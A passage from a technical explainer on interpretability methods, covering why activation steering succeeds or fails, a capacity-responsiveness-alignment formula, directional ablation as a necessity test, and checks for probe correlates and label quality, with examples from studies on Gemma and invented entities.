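| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | Same as successful prompts | The right token is ranked 2nd to 5th |
| Chaotic | 10–27% | High sensitivity, far from the average activation | Unstable layer, so try a neighbouring one |
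| Low engagement | About 10% | Low sensitivity, low projection | The model barely processes the prompt |

The groups overlap considerably, so they work better as a checklist than as firm categories. The interpretation of the largest group is also doubtful, because a negative projection doesn't have to mean missing knowledge. Billa steered non-target prompts with the difference in means between target and non-target prompts, so the non-target prompts lie further back along that direction by construction.

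Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derive a formula for how the same edit can work on one prompt and fail on another. They measure a concept by q, the total probability of its words as the next token. For a small edit,

change in q ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is the standard deviation of the logit changes that the edit causes, with each token weighted by its probability. It is low if the edit has little effect on later layers. Responsiveness equals √(q(1 − q)), so it is low when the concept's words are very unlikely or almost certain. Alignment is the correlation between the logit changes and membership in the concept's word list.

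If q is 0.1, responsiveness is 0.3. With a capacity of 0.2 and an alignment of 0.5, the edit raises q by 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03. On a prompt where the alignment is −0.5, the same edit lowers q by 0.03. This would explain a difference in means that makes fabrication worse. Computing the alignment on the prompts about invented entities would test this explanation.

Across 50 concepts in four models, Shafran and Geva found that low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84 per cent, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 per cent. Capacity was concentrated in roughly 1 per cent of the activation's dimensions, and those dimensions varied with the prompt. When they trained probes only within high-capacity directions, median steering performance improved by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell by just 3 per cent.

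### Removing the direction as a check of necessity

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to change a behaviour. Removing it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. For a direction d of length 1, the edit is

x′ = x − (x · d) d

If x is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), removing the component of x along d leaves (0, 4). Every prompt then has a value of 0 along d, so the later layers can't use that direction to distinguish between prompts.

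The check requires a behaviour that occurs without steering. Gemma refused about 30 per cent of the questions about invented entities, so a researcher could remove a detector's direction and count how many of those refusals remain. Galeone and colleagues made a narrower check. When they removed the hand-picked detector's component from a late activation for "Norlandia", the model still predicted the fragment "Nor" as the next token. The component therefore has little influence on copying the name, but refusals may or may not depend on it.

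Ferrando and colleagues did test refusals. They altered every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-entity latent's direction, and refusals fell sharply. Removing the direction avoids a problem with their steering edits, which were about twice as long as the activations and so might work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

A removal that changes nothing is harder to interpret. In the example with two perfect detectors, deleting one entry leaves the other intact. The remedy is to train a new probe after each removal and repeat until no probe succeeds, as INLP does, with the same number of random directions removed as a control. Later layers may also recompute the information, which is a reason to remove it at every layer. And if natural activations all have a value near 50 along d, setting it to 0 is itself a drastic edit.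 Replacing it with the average value, m, is gentler:

x′ = x − (x · d − m) d

Adding and removing the same direction gives four possible outcomes:

| Adding it changes the behaviour | Removing it changes the behaviour | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses the direction at that place |
| Yes | No | The push works by an unusual route, or the model has other copies of the information |
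| No | Yes | The behaviour needs the direction, but more of it adds nothing or other conditions are missing |
| No | No | The direction is a correlate, the model doesn't use it there, or other copies compensate |

### Tests for the competing explanations

The probe may be detecting a correlate of the concept. Testing this would require prompts that contain one without the other, such as real but unusual names and invented facts in ordinary words. A sharp fall in accuracy on those prompts would support this explanation, as would a removal test in which deleting the probe's direction has no effect but deleting another direction does.

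The labels need checking too. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted an error in a model's written reasoning and used probes to predict whether the model would ignore the error, correct it or follow it to a wrong answer. With labels from a keyword rule, the probes were 99.9 per cent accurate. When a language model relabelled the same examples, accuracy fell to 75.0 per cent, because the rule's labels had partly reflected the kind of error planted and the probes had largely been detecting the labelling rule.

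Another possibility is that the model holds the information but doesn't use it at the edited layer and token. The broadest test is to replace the whole activation at different layers and tokens. A more specific test would add and remove the same concept's direction at the name in the middle layers and at the final token in the late layers. The explanation holds if both edits change refusals at the name and neither does at the final token. Testing the latents from both Gemma studies on the same questions, with the same kind of edit, would come close to this.

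The edit may also have been too simple. Jia and Mu tested this on Gemma-2-9B-IT. Across 11,556 generated texts, steering along one probe direction didn't reliably change how the model handled planted errors in any setting, and random directions did equally well. They then steered along eight directions from the probe's weights. At the strongest setting, 14 of the 57 continuations (25 per cent) that had followed the error no longer did, compared with at most 5 per cent for a single direction. Continuations that had ignored the error hardly changed.

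This is only mild support, since 25 per cent was the best of 66 settings and its confidence interval runs from 15 to 37 per cent. Steering with eight random directions of the same total length would show how much of the gain came from the extra directions and how much from a bigger disturbance. A stronger test would compute a separate direction for each prompt from the model's gradients and compare it with a fixed vector of equal length. If the prompt-specific edits work on new prompts and the fixed one doesn't, the fixed vector was too simple. If neither works, a more elaborate edit at the same place is unlikely to help, and the next step is to try a different place.
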